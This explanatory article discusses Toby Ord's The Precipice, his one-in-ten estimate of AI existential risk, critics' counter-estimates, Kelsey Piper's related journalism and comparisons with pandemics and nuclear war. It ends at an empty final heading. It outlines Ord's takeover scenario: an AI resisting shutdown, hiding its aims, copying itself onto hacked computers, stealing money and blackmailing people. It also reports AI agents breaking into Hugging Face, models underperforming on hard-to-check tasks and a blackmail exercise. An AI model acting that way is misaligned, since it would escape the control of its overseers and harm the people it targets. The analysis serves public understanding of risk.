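# Kelsey Piper, Toby Ord's The Precipice, and AI among existential risks

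## What did Kelsey Piper write about The Precipice?

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* is a book by the Australian philosopher Toby Ord about the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Bloomsbury published it in Britain on 5 March 2020, and the American edition followed on 24 March, in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic. Ord concludes that reducing such dangers is "the fundamental challenge of our time", in the words of EA Forum's *The Precipice*. (EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good.) Ord calls the period since the first atomic bomb test in 1945 "the Precipice", because people gained the power to destroy themselves without the wisdom to be sure they wouldn't. He expects it to last a few centuries at most, since humanity will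 either reduce the danger or succumb to it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He attributes nearly all of that risk to human activity and very little to asteroids and other natural hazards. The largest risk is unaligned AI, meaning an AI system whose goals conflict with human values, which he gives about a one in ten chance of causing such a catastrophe.

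Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious case, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would also qualify, as would a permanent dystopia, such as a totalitarian state that nobody could ever overthrow. A war or plague that killed most people alive would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, so it covers more than the chance of extinction.

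Ord wrote the book while he was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had studied at Oxford under the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. According to The New York Review of Books, he gave the book's advance and royalties to charity. His earlier work on global health and poverty led him to found Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. *Toby Ord Q&A 2020* (2020), the notice for a conference session with him, puts their pledges at more than $1.4 billion. He also co-founded the effective altruism movement.

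Kelsey Piper, an American journalist, also came out of that movement. At Stanford, where she earned a degree in symbolic systems in 2016, she founded the student group Stanford Effective Altruism and joined Giving What We Can, pledging 30 percent of her lifetime income. She then led the writing team at Triplebyte, a company that screened technical job applicants, and in September 2018 she joined the news site Vox. There she wrote for Future Perfect, a new section that covered major world problems from an effective altruist perspective. By August 2022, according to EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper*, she had published more than 300 articles, on subjects from cash transfers and deworming to global catastrophic risk. In 2025 she moved to The Argument, a magazine where she has written a lot about reading scores in American schools.

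### Her coverage of Ord and his subject

A search found no Vox article by Piper about Ord or *The Precipice*. She may well have mentioned the book in passing, either in one of 300 articles or in the Future Perfect newsletter, whose introduction the section's writers took turns writing. A full review or an interview would be harder to overlook. Its absence is a little surprising, because the book's subject suits Future Perfect so well. The EA Forum's list of her Vox work by topic includes human extinction, nuclear winter, pandemic preparedness and the "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might by default bring civilisation down.

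Other people conducted the three interviews with Ord that are easily credited to Piper. Vox's *Toby Ord on existential risk, Donald Trump, and thinking in probabilities* (2020), published on 9 April, is a long conversation from Ezra Klein's podcast. Its introduction gives Ord's estimate as a one in six chance of humanity "going completely extinct" by the end of the century. This is wrong, because Ord's figure also covers unrecoverable collapse and lasting dystopia, so his estimate for extinction alone must be lower. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) had correctly given the number as the chance of existential catastrophe. The earliest interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), appeared on 7 March, two days after the British edition of the book. It was an episode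 of the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism.

The closest match in Piper's own work is "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity", a nine-question explainer that Vox ran on 21 December 2018, some fifteen months before Ord's book. In the opening she reports that prominent figures at Oxford and Berkeley, and many AI researchers, believe that advanced AI, if people deploy it carelessly, "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". This is nearly the same idea as Ord's definition, since the loss is permanent and a civilisation can suffer it without dying out. But she attributes the belief to other people, and nothing in the passage connects it with Ord.

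Piper's own claims are more modest. She writes that these worries "are rooted in research", and that people talk past each other about AI largely because they use the word for so many different things. She also acknowledges doubters, some of whom think advanced AI is too distant to be worth thinking about yet, while others fear that hype about the field's power could kill it early. She notes that even people who agree about the danger disagree about what to do. The opening contains no probability, so readers can't tell from it whether Piper would have accepted one in ten.

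In 2019 Piper wrote about two of the philosophical questions behind existential risk. In *Human extinction would be a uniquely awful tragedy*, Piper (2019) asked why people don't act as though that were true, and that September she discussed the argument that this century may be the most important in history. On 6 February 2020, a month before Ord's book came out, she published "Don't scold people for worrying about the coronavirus".

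All of those pieces are older than the book, so none can be a response to it. Her later work on AI moved towards reporting on companies and legislation. Around 2024, her Vox author page listed articles on a California AI safety bill and on OpenAI's treatment of former employees. It also listed "Where AI predictions go wrong", subtitled "Both skeptics and boosters are too sure of themselves." The subtitle is about AI predictions, so it would be a stretch to read it as a verdict on *The Precipice*, though it might suggest some doubt about any confident number, including Ord's.

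### How Future Perfect paid its way and chose its subjects

Vox launched the section on 15 October 2018. Nieman Lab reported that the Rockefeller Foundation was giving Vox $380,000 for it over 14 months. Its three writers would be Piper, Abby Higgins and Dylan Matthews, who had already written for Vox about effective altruism and about donating a kidney to a stranger. Other donors took over after the Rockefeller grant ended. The EA Forum's *Future Perfect* lists James McClave (2020), Animal Charity Evaluators (2020 to 2021) and the BEMC Foundation (2021 to 2023) among the major ones. By August 2022 the team had grown to nine.

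The donors seem not to have interfered in the coverage, at least at the start. The summary of Piper's 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, says the Rockefeller money came with "very little editorial direction". According to the summary, newsrooms are influenced more by competition for readers, which rewards quick pieces on topical politics. Piper told 80,000 Hours that Future Perfect meant instead to make room for substantial coverage with no tie to the news cycle, and the donations paid for such articles when advertising might not have.

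The choice of subjects came from effective altruism, and Piper was open about it. On launch day she announced the section on EA Forum in *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world* (Piper, 2018). She wrote that it would aim to cover every cause that gets a lot of discussion within the movement, though probably in different proportions from the movement's own priorities. She had in mind outsiders who had never heard, for instance, what research had found about how cash transfers affect people who don't receive them. She also had in mind committed effective altruists with no outlet for that commitment, who could use the articles to learn more of what she called "EA conventional wisdom".

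A journalist who sets out to explain conventional wisdom accurately does useful work, but may never check whether that wisdom is right. A section that takes its list of causes from one movement will also give existential risk more space than most newspapers do, however fair each article is. The amount of coverage therefore mostly reflects that list and is poor evidence of how serious the danger is.

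The section was less detached from the news than its founders had planned. *One year of Future Perfect*, a review of its first year, describes the founding idea as "a refuge from the daily news cycle" and explains how the writers found ways back into that cycle. For example, Piper and her colleague Sigal Samuel followed the rise of plant-based burgers because new products gave them a reason to write about farm animals. In *Future Perfect*, her talk about that year, Piper put the pace at three to four articles a week, sometimes five, and said it had surprised her when she started. A 480-page book with a long argument about probability is hard to fit into that schedule, which may be part of why Vox's main treatment of Ord was an interview of nearly an hour and a half. This is a guess, and no one at Vox has given it as the reason.

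### The worry about closeness

Ord co-founded the movement Piper belongs to, and she joined his giving society as a student. If both learned about existential risk from the same circle of people, their agreement about it may be closer to one judgement than to two independent ones, even though he is an Oxford philosopher and she writes for a general news site.

Piper and Ord moved in a small circle. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Piper in February 2019 and Ord a year later. In October 2020, according to EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's conference organisers posted a session in which Wiblin, Michael Levine and Piper discussed how to communicate the movement's ideas accurately. A month later, the movement took the unusual step of using a news article about its own people as teaching material, when the EA Handbook (2020), in *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat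 to humanity*, linked to Piper's Vox explainer as its reading on AI risk.

None of this makes her account inaccurate. The ties also have an advantage, because the research on AI risk was scattered and technical in 2018, and a reporter who already knew it was less likely to garble it. The slip about extinction in the introduction to Klein's podcast is a fair example of a newsroom misstating a careful definition.

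Some effective altruists thought Future Perfect fell short of their standards, despite its ties to their movement. On 26 January 2019, little more than three months after the section launched, an EA Forum member who writes as kbog posted a complaint titled "Vox's 'Future Perfect' column frequently has flawed journalism", which drew 25 comments. Judging by the title, the complaint was about the section's accuracy, not its closeness to effective altruism. It was posted more than a year before *The Precipice* came out, so it has no bearing on how anyone at Vox treated the book.

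Vox's rules address part of the problem. Its ethics guidelines (Vox, 2018) require staff to withdraw from a story, publicly disclose a conflict of interest, or do both, "when editorially appropriate". The open-ended list of examples includes personal or family relationships, financial investments and relevant political activity, but not belonging to the same intellectual movement as the person one writes about. Under the guidelines, staff also should not donate to causes that could compromise their coverage. Future Perfect's rules were looser. According to the ethics statement on Piper's author page, its writers may cover organisations to which they have given money, provided they disclose this where relevant. Without that exception, the section probably could not have employed Piper, who had pledged 30 percent of her income to charity. Vox's current guidelines (Vox, 2026) also commit the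 site to disclosing any current grant or investment relationship with a company it writes about.

If Piper had reviewed *The Precipice*, it would have been sensible to tell readers in a sentence that Ord had founded a society she joined. Such a disclosure is easy to make, but it leaves readers to work out how the connection affected the article.

Piper's record on stories close to the effective altruism movement counts in her favour. In November 2022, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, she published her direct messages with its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the movement's most prominent donors. In May 2024 she reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had not known of the equity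 provision, she published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim. Those stories were about conduct, and documents could settle who was telling the truth, but they can't settle whether one in six is a reasonable estimate. The assumptions a reporter shares with her subject are hardest to notice on that sort of question.

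## How did Ord arrive at one in ten for AI?

Ord multiplied two probabilities to get one in ten. He thinks there is about an even chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity in the next hundred years, and about a one in five chance that humanity would then lose control of its future. He gave this breakdown in a March 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues. The online post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the thirteen pages of *The Precipice* that explain his reasoning.

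### The argument step by step

Ord starts with a 2016 survey of more than 300 leading researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. On average they saw a 50 percent chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10 percent chance that it would do so by 2025. Ord treats these answers as a sign of what experts find plausible, and warns that they disagreed a lot. The answers also depended on the wording of the question. *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (Fodor 2020) quotes a footnote in which Ord adds that some of the researchers were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, and their date for a 50 percent chance was 2138. Ord's own date for a 50 percent chance, about 2120, lies between the two.

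Humans' mental abilities, including their ability to work together, let them control what happens to chimpanzees and blackbirds. If researchers built something with greater abilities, Ord argues, people should expect to lose that position unless they had a very good plan for keeping it. They could try to make systems that always obey, or systems whose goals match human ones. The few researchers working on such plans have found them much harder than they expected.

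To explain the difficulty, Ord describes reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and learns which ones earn reward. The rule for what earns reward is called the reward function. Designers can write it by hand, as when an Atari-playing system is rewarded for points, or the system can infer it from an expert, as when it learns to avoid obstacles by observing someone flying a drone. Ord thinks neither method would capture human values, because these values are too subtle to write down, nobody can yet infer them fully from behaviour, and people disagree with each other and change their minds. A system trained on a flawed version of human values would pursue some of what people care about and neglect the rest, and a more capable system would do more damage through that neglect. This is his optimistic case, because it assumes that the builders are trying to get human values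 right, while some may mainly want to win a war or make money.

Ord doubts that people could switch off a system that went wrong. A system collects no more reward once someone has switched it off, so a system that can foresee this has a reason to prevent it, even without fear or a will to live. It has a similar reason to stop people from rewriting its reward function, and to gather money, computers and human helpers, which are useful for almost any goal. Since people would interfere if they knew, it also has a reason to hide all this until they can no longer resist.

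Sceptics joke that such a system would have to be smart enough to conquer the world but too stupid to notice that nobody wanted it to. Ord replies that it would notice, but researchers don't know how to build a system that would then correct its goals instead of overcoming the people who object.

An AI system would not need robots either. Ord points out that Hitler and Stalin took control of large parts of the world by using words to get other people to fight for them. In one possible route he sketches, an AI system hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more, steals money from the bank accounts on them, and pays or blackmails people to do physical work. Human criminals have already used all of these methods. The last stage, from something like a rich criminal underworld to control of the world, is more speculative. Ord suggests several ways it could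 happen, such as the system inventing new weapons or manipulating the leaders of major powers.

Ord says much less about why the outcome would be permanent. The backup copies would make the system nearly impossible to remove, and it would resist new goals and so keep its old ones. He doesn't think the system would necessarily kill everyone. In the interview he suggests that it might keep people around because they were the most interesting thing within its reach. He would still call that an existential catastrophe, since humanity would never again choose its own future. He dates such a catastrophe to the point of no return, so a takeover in 2110 would count towards his estimate for the next hundred years even if the worst of it came later.

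One objection is that researchers who foresaw the danger would refuse to build such a system. Ord answers that the people who go ahead will be the ones who think the danger is small. Others might accept a 10 percent risk of disaster if they expected to keep most of the benefits. He admits that the case for AI risk is the most speculative case for a major risk in his book.

### The arithmetic

Ord offers less evidence for the one in five than for the even chance. He supports the even chance with surveys of experts and the public. For the one in five, he relies on the arguments above and on the fact that people who work on aligning AI with human values aren't very hopeful. He finds it hard to see how anyone could be much more than 80 percent confident that humanity would stay in charge.

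In the same 2016 survey, half of the respondents put the chance that the long-term effect of such AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" at 5 percent or more. Ord takes this to mean that the typical leading researcher sees a one in twenty chance, which he finds remarkable. That is a quarter of his own estimate of one in five. He follows the researchers on whether such AI will arrive but is much more worried than they are about what happens next. He may be right to listen to the specialists in this danger, who have thought about it most, but people who choose to work on a danger were probably more worried about it than their colleagues to begin with. The results of a 2022 survey were closer to Ord's view. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who answered saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or of similarly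 permanent and severe disempowerment.

The table below illustrates how the result changes with each probability. Only the 10 percent in the middle is Ord's estimate.

| Chance that such AI arrives within a century | If the chance of then losing control is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% | **10%** | 25% |
| 100% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

Even certainty that such AI will arrive would only double Ord's figure. The chance of losing control of it makes a bigger difference, because people disagree about it much more. Ord suggested in the interview that a reasonable starting point might be anywhere from 5 to 95 percent. If such AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving, the total risk is between 2.5 and 47.5 percent.

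Ord's estimate is a degree of belief, because no one can measure a probability like this by counting past cases. He calls his approach ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which means starting with an initial probability and revising it as evidence comes in. He rejects the idea that the initial probability should be close to zero until someone proves the danger. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that this approach might lead people to worry most about whatever they understood least. Ord agreed that something has to limit which possibilities deserve concern. He said he would be a lot less concerned about AI without the comparison to humanity's own rise and the arguments about why a system would deceive people. Anyone who finds those arguments weak therefore has a good reason to choose a lower number.

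Ord asks readers to trust only the order of magnitude. In the book, he writes that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means roughly 3 to 30 percent. In the interview, he said that even 2 percent was "just not all that different" from his own figure and would call for much the same actions.

Ord's estimate also allows for prevention, because he expects near misses to frighten people into acting as the technology matures. If people mostly kept ignoring the dangers, he thinks the total risk from all sources would be about twice as high. Allowing for prevention makes the one in ten estimate hard to check even in hindsight, since a safe century could mean that the danger was always small or that people took warnings like his seriously.

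### Fodor's one in 2,000

Fodor complains that Ord gives numbers without explaining how he derived them. The interview partly addresses this by splitting the number into two, but the second is still a judgement. Fodor's alternative has four steps. He gives the same even chance that AI that outperforms people at essentially everything will arrive within a century. He then gives a 10 percent chance to each of three further steps: that it gains the power to dominate humanity, that it has a reason to, and that it either causes extinction or keeps control permanently.

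0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

Fodor's estimate is one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's. Both start from an even chance that advanced AI arrives, so they disagree only about what would happen afterwards. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe after its arrival at one in five, while Fodor puts it at one in a thousand.

Fodor doubts that power comes from intelligence. He notes that Hitler and Stalin were not the greatest minds of their time and that they took over existing governments by inspiring loyalty and fear, which he thinks would be hard for an AI system with no body. A commenter on the review replied that people were conducting their social lives through laptop screens during the pandemic. The commenter added that Ord's argument doesn't need the word "intelligence", because future AI systems might have more of whatever ability lets someone dominate others.

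Fodor's objection about motive is better. To explain why an AI system would resist shutdown, Ord assumes that it is trying to get as much reward as possible. People often settle for what is good enough or act from habit, and an AI system might too. Fodor also thinks that engineers may first reach human-level AI by simulating a human brain in detail, in which case they could teach it values roughly as parents teach children. Ord presents reinforcement learning as only one leading route to advanced AI, but his argument about shutdown depends heavily on it.

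Fodor puts the chance of permanence at 10 percent, arguing that a system clever enough to rule the world might change its goals over time, as people do. That looks low, because a system that already had the means and a reason to take over would usually have the same means and reason to stay in power.

The commenter went through Fodor's steps with different numbers and got about 1 percent, assuming that a single AI system would have to overpower everyone. When the commenter instead imagined a large share of the world's AI systems acting together, the estimate rose to about 8 percent, close to Ord's.

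Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, asks which disasters the one in ten includes. Ord writes mainly about a system that schemes to seize power. Aird lists four other possibilities:

- systems that try to do what their operators want but make catastrophic mistakes
- systems that obey a malicious or power-hungry operator
- systems that faithfully pursue what people think they value, when people are wrong about it
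- systems with no goals of their own that cause harm as a side effect, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategies

Ord mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to AI as "other threats". If he left them out of his figure and they are substantial, his total for AI should be higher than one in ten. His arithmetic in the interview suggests that the figure is fairly broad, because it covers any way in which humanity fails to stay in charge. It's still unclear whether that includes a dictator with obedient AI, since a human would be in charge. Aird was also surprised that Ord would claim to be within a factor of three on a subject like this.

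### Ord's second look in 2024

In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviewed the main risks from his book. When he wrote it, the leading AI systems were game players such as AlphaZero, which learned by trying to win. Language models had since replaced them. These are not inherently agents, or systems that pursue goals, so the book's takeover story no longer applied directly. They had also been trained on an enormous amount of text about human values. Ord said the challenge was now to make AI systems care about ethics, rather than to give them enough information about it.

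That weakens the part of his 2020 argument about how hard it is to convey human values to a machine. It affects the part about motive less, because he had always assumed that a dangerous system would understand what people wanted.

Ord also suggested that language models might level off near the human range because they learn from human writing. He weighed these hopeful signs against the race between Microsoft and Google, which he feared would push AI companies into riskier releases. But governments had begun to take the danger seriously. He called the overall picture for AI mixed and gave no new number, saying none of his estimates had moved that far.

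### Piper on the same steps

Piper opened her 2018 explainer by tying the danger to advanced AI that people deploy "carelessly". Ord's argument is more pessimistic, because he thinks careful builders could fail too. Piper returned to the subject in 2022 with *AI experts are increasingly afraid of what they're creating*. Her fullest later account is *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument in 2025. It reviews a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI, meaning AI smarter than people at everything, would almost certainly kill everyone. Piper says she agrees with about half of the book.

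She accepts the step about power. Her example is her own children, who try to deceive one parent about what the other said without realising that parents can text each other. She thinks human plans to contain a superintelligence would be about as good as a five-year-old's plan to steal ice cream. This makes Ord's point without using his example of dictators, so it avoids Fodor's complaint that dictators aren't especially clever.

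She was uncertain about whether companies can give AI the right goals both before and after reading the book. She describes Microsoft's chatbot threatening a *New York Times* reporter, and OpenAI's trouble getting ChatGPT to please users without flattering them into thinking they are geniuses. She also notes that training works reliably on some things, since AI will answer "four" every time someone asks for two plus two. She wishes Yudkowsky and Soares had done more to show that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals. Fodor has a similar doubt about reward-maximising systems.

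Piper gives no probability for any of these steps. She guesses that current projects will produce AI that is "superintelligent in some respects but far from a general superintelligence", but accepts that everybody would die if someone did build a general superintelligence. Taken literally, that is a much worse outlook than Ord's 80 percent chance that humans stay in charge, and it is hard to reconcile with her uncertainty about AI's goals. She is firmer that no company should be trying to build superintelligence. People would not dismiss a nuclear weapons programme at Microsoft, she argues, just because the company was probably overstating its progress.

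### Evidence from 2026

Some sceptics still deny that such AI is close. Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create it. Even if he is right about those two companies, Ord's even chance covers anyone who might succeed by about 2120. The trend also counts against the idea that AI would level off near the human range. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written after OpenAI agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, describes AI systems as now equal to or better than top human hackers. In 2020 Ord could write that no existing system was capable of any stage of his takeover scenario, which begins with hacking. An even chance by 2120 now looks too low, though raising it could at most double his total.

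Evidence about whether people would keep control is harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, describes models that aim to look successful and put little effort into tasks that are very hard to check. It reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often seemed much less well aligned in use than the company's own descriptions suggested. This fits Ord's worry about flawed reward functions, but bluffing on an essay isn't the same as trying to seize power. Anthropic's well-known blackmail exercise seems closer to his argument about self-preservation. It deserves somewhat less weight, however, because a member of the company's alignment team, quoted in Willison (2026), said its purpose was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers.

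The Hugging Face break-in was real. OpenAI had turned off some of the model's usual safeguards for a cybersecurity test, and some experts blamed a badly built test environment. The Astral Codex Ten post argues that such explanations miss the point, and that a misaligned AI went rogue. It also calls the break-in a natural outgrowth of what people already knew, that AI systems have schemed to cheat on benchmarks for years and that they can now hack very well. If the agents broke in to get a better score, that is close to what Ord predicted, since the attack would have been a means to a goal that had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Ord also expected near misses like this one to make people more careful, and his estimate of one in ten already assumed that reaction.

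## How does AI compare with pandemics and other risks?

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a one in ten chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by about 2120. That is three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, which would come from pathogens that people had deliberately modified or made, and a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war. The book lists his estimates in a table, most of which Aird copied into a public database of risk estimates in 2020.

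| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
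| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% |

If these risks were independent, the chance of escaping all of them would be the chances of escaping each one, multiplied together. The last two rows are too small to matter:

0.9 × 0.967 × 0.967 × 0.98 × 0.999³ × 0.9999² ≈ 0.82

That leaves an 18 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with Ord's one in six, or about 17 percent. The inputs are too rough for that difference to be meaningful. The risks also aren't really independent, since an AI system trying to seize power might use a pathogen to do it.

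Without AI, the total falls to about 9 percent, or one in eleven. Someone who rejects the whole argument about AI could therefore still agree with Ord that this is a dangerous century. But well over half of that 9 percent comes from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which have the least evidence behind them. The "other" row combines dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird was surprised that Ord rated the "other" row 20 times as risky as nuclear war and the "unforeseen" row 33 times as risky.

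Ord estimates the total risk at one in six, after allowing for the precautions he expects people to take. He thinks it would be about one in three if they made no serious effort.

### What 2,000 centuries of survival can prove

The table's estimates for natural risks are the best supported. As Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues, *Homo sapiens* has been around for about 2,000 centuries. If natural events had a 1 percent chance of wiping out the species each century, its chance of lasting this long would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 2,000 times, or about two in a billion, so the real risk must be far lower. The argument also covers undiscovered natural dangers, because humans survived those too, but it assumes that natural risk hasn't been rising.

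Ord says this record points to a risk below one in 2,000 per century. Elsewhere in the interview he says the total natural risk can't be much above one in 10,000, which is harder to support with the same record. A species facing a one in 2,000 risk every century would have a 37 percent chance of lasting 2,000 centuries, so its survival would not be very surprising. Counting the whole history of the genus *Homo*, which is much older than our species, would lower the limit.

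None of this helps with new technology. People had lived with nuclear weapons for only 75 years when Ord's book came out, and technologies that don't exist yet have no record at all, as *Global catastrophic risk* also notes. If the risk had been one in six per century since 1945, humanity would still have had an 87 percent chance of reaching 2020. Surviving the Cold War is therefore weak evidence against Ord's total.

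Natural pandemics fall somewhere in between. Air travel spreads disease faster than anything in the Stone Age could, but people now understand germs, have antibiotics and know how to quarantine. Ord isn't sure how these changes balance out. He discusses natural pandemics among the future risks in his book, not the natural ones, and puts their risk at one in 10,000. Aird adds that humanity's survival record is a better guide to the risk of extinction than to the risk of collapse or dystopia.

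### Why Covid-19 didn't come close

The worst pandemics in history were not existential catastrophes. The flu of 1918 killed 3 to 6 percent of the world's population, and the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans. European diseases may have killed as many as 90 percent of the people in the Americas. If a plague as deadly as the Black Death spread worldwide today, it would kill billions, but it would not be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if the survivors rebuilt.

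Ord told Axios in March 2020 that Covid-19 was not a plausible existential threat and didn't compare with the plague or the 1918 flu, but the response to it bothered him. He said people learn mostly by trial and error and stop paying for defences once their memory of the last disaster fades. That approach works poorly for disasters that happen once a century, and it can't work for an existential catastrophe, which can only happen once.

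Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is more than 300 times as likely as a natural one to cause an existential catastrophe. He told Koehler that the difference was intent. Evolution favours pathogens that spread, whether or not they kill the host, while someone making a weapon may want to kill as many people as possible. Ord sees relatively little existential risk in laboratories that make diseases more dangerous to study them, because the results are still fairly close to the wild versions. He worries more about military programmes, and about cults that want to kill everyone, although cults have much less money than armies.

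Governments have put little effort into preventing pandemics. In 2020 the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's. Laboratories also make mistakes. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock, escaped from a British research site through a badly maintained pipe. The laboratory made repairs and got its licence back, but leaked again two weeks later.

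Ord's point about intent may also explain why he ranks AI as a greater risk than pandemics. The AI system in his takeover scenario could notice people's efforts to stop it and change its plans, which even a cleverly designed pathogen can't do when people are working on a vaccine. The system would also still be there after the first attack.

### Fodor's objections

Fodor, whose estimate for AI is 200 times lower than Ord's, disagrees even more about engineered pandemics. He thinks five things would all have to happen for one to cause extinction, and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened:

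- A pathogen capable of causing human extinction is biologically possible (1 percent).
- Someone could make it within the next century (10 percent).
- Someone does make it and release it (20 percent).
- Public health measures fail in every major country (10 percent).
- Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late (10 percent).

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000002

That is one in 500,000, less than a ten-thousandth of Ord's one in 30.

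Fodor's argument depends most on its first step. He takes 7,000 people as roughly the smallest population that could keep the species going, so to cause extinction a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of humanity. No known disease that spreads between people comes near that. He also doubts that a designer could simply add every dangerous property to one organism, because improving one property tends to weaken another.

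He argues that very few groups have ever wanted to kill everyone, and that a state would gain little from a weapon that might kill its own people. Such a weapon would be a poor deterrent, because a country can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, but proving that it had a deadly pathogen might give other countries enough information to prepare a defence. It would also be hard for a secret programme to test whether its pathogen worked without attracting attention.

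Ord worries that as biotechnology gets cheaper, more people will have access to it, including some who are malicious. Fodor replies that the same trend gives more people the means to detect and cure diseases, and that far more researchers want to do that than want to cause harm. This objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to find a remedy and get it to people in time. But an attacker who wants to cause extinction has to reach nearly everyone, and Fodor thinks a good response in a single country would probably prevent it.

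His estimate is also narrower than Ord's, because it leaves out pandemics that kill most people and permanently end civilisation. Fodor points out that society in Europe and Mesoamerica survived enormous losses to disease. But those losses were regional, and there were always unaffected people elsewhere. A worldwide plague with the same death rate might be harder to recover from.

Fodor's one percent for the first step, that such a pathogen could exist, is a very confident judgement about the limits of biology. Treating that step as certain and keeping Fodor's other numbers gives one in 5,000. This is close to a 2017 estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, which Aird lists. They put the risk of an existential catastrophe from biological warfare or terrorism at about 0.0002 percent a year, or roughly 0.02 percent a century. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 175 times higher.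 Unfamiliarity with Ord's way of thinking can't explain the lower number, because Snyder-Beattie also worked with Ord on the mathematics of natural risk.

AI could change several of Fodor's steps. A system that was good at biology might make a dangerous pathogen easier to design and let a small group do work that once needed a large staff. It could also speed up the search for a vaccine. Ord's table has no separate row for pandemics that people start with the help of AI. These would seem to belong under engineered pandemics, so better AI could raise that estimate even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

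### Does everyone put AI first?

An informal survey at the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risk Conference ranked the risks in a similar order to Ord's. The median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 5 percent from superintelligent AI, 2 percent from the worst engineered pandemic and 1 percent from nuclear war. Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology also got 5 percent, though few people now mention them alongside AI. The median for extinction from all causes was 19 percent, slightly above Ord's total, even though his covers more kinds of catastrophe and a longer period.

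Fodor puts AI further ahead of engineered pandemics than Ord does. His 0.05 percent estimate for AI is 250 times his estimate for engineered pandemics, although the AI figure covers permanent domination as well as extinction. His criticism is a good reason to doubt the size of both risks, but not to think that Ord ranked them in the wrong order.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Aird warns that many of the people in the database had probably seen each other's estimates or talked at length. He also found it hard to tell exactly what some of them were estimating. The order could still be right, but a dozen people who reached it after reading the same few books should not count as a dozen independent sources.

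### Nuclear war and climate change

Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at one in 1,000. A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity in days, but he thinks it would be unlikely to leave no survivors, or none who could ever recover. Aird's database includes higher estimates. The conference's estimate of 1 percent is ten times Ord's, even though it covers only extinction.

Ord considers war a bigger danger than that row shows. He treats conflict between great powers as a risk factor, something that makes other catastrophes more likely, and thinks it adds more than one percentage point to the century's total risk. A war could push governments into building biological weapons, for instance, or into deploying AI systems they didn't trust. Ord's guess for climate change as a risk factor is between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. These amounts shouldn't be added to the table, because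 the harm would mostly come through risks it already lists.

Ord had hoped to reassure readers about the most extreme climate scenario, in which the oceans evaporate and the Earth becomes like Venus. He found a paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause it. Then he learned of a "moist greenhouse" effect that might raise temperatures by about 40°C. Scientists think this probably can't happen either, but they are less sure. Even without it, burning all the fossil fuels that people are confident they can reach could bring 9 to 13°C of warming by 2300, according to leading climate models.

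### How Piper weighed the dangers

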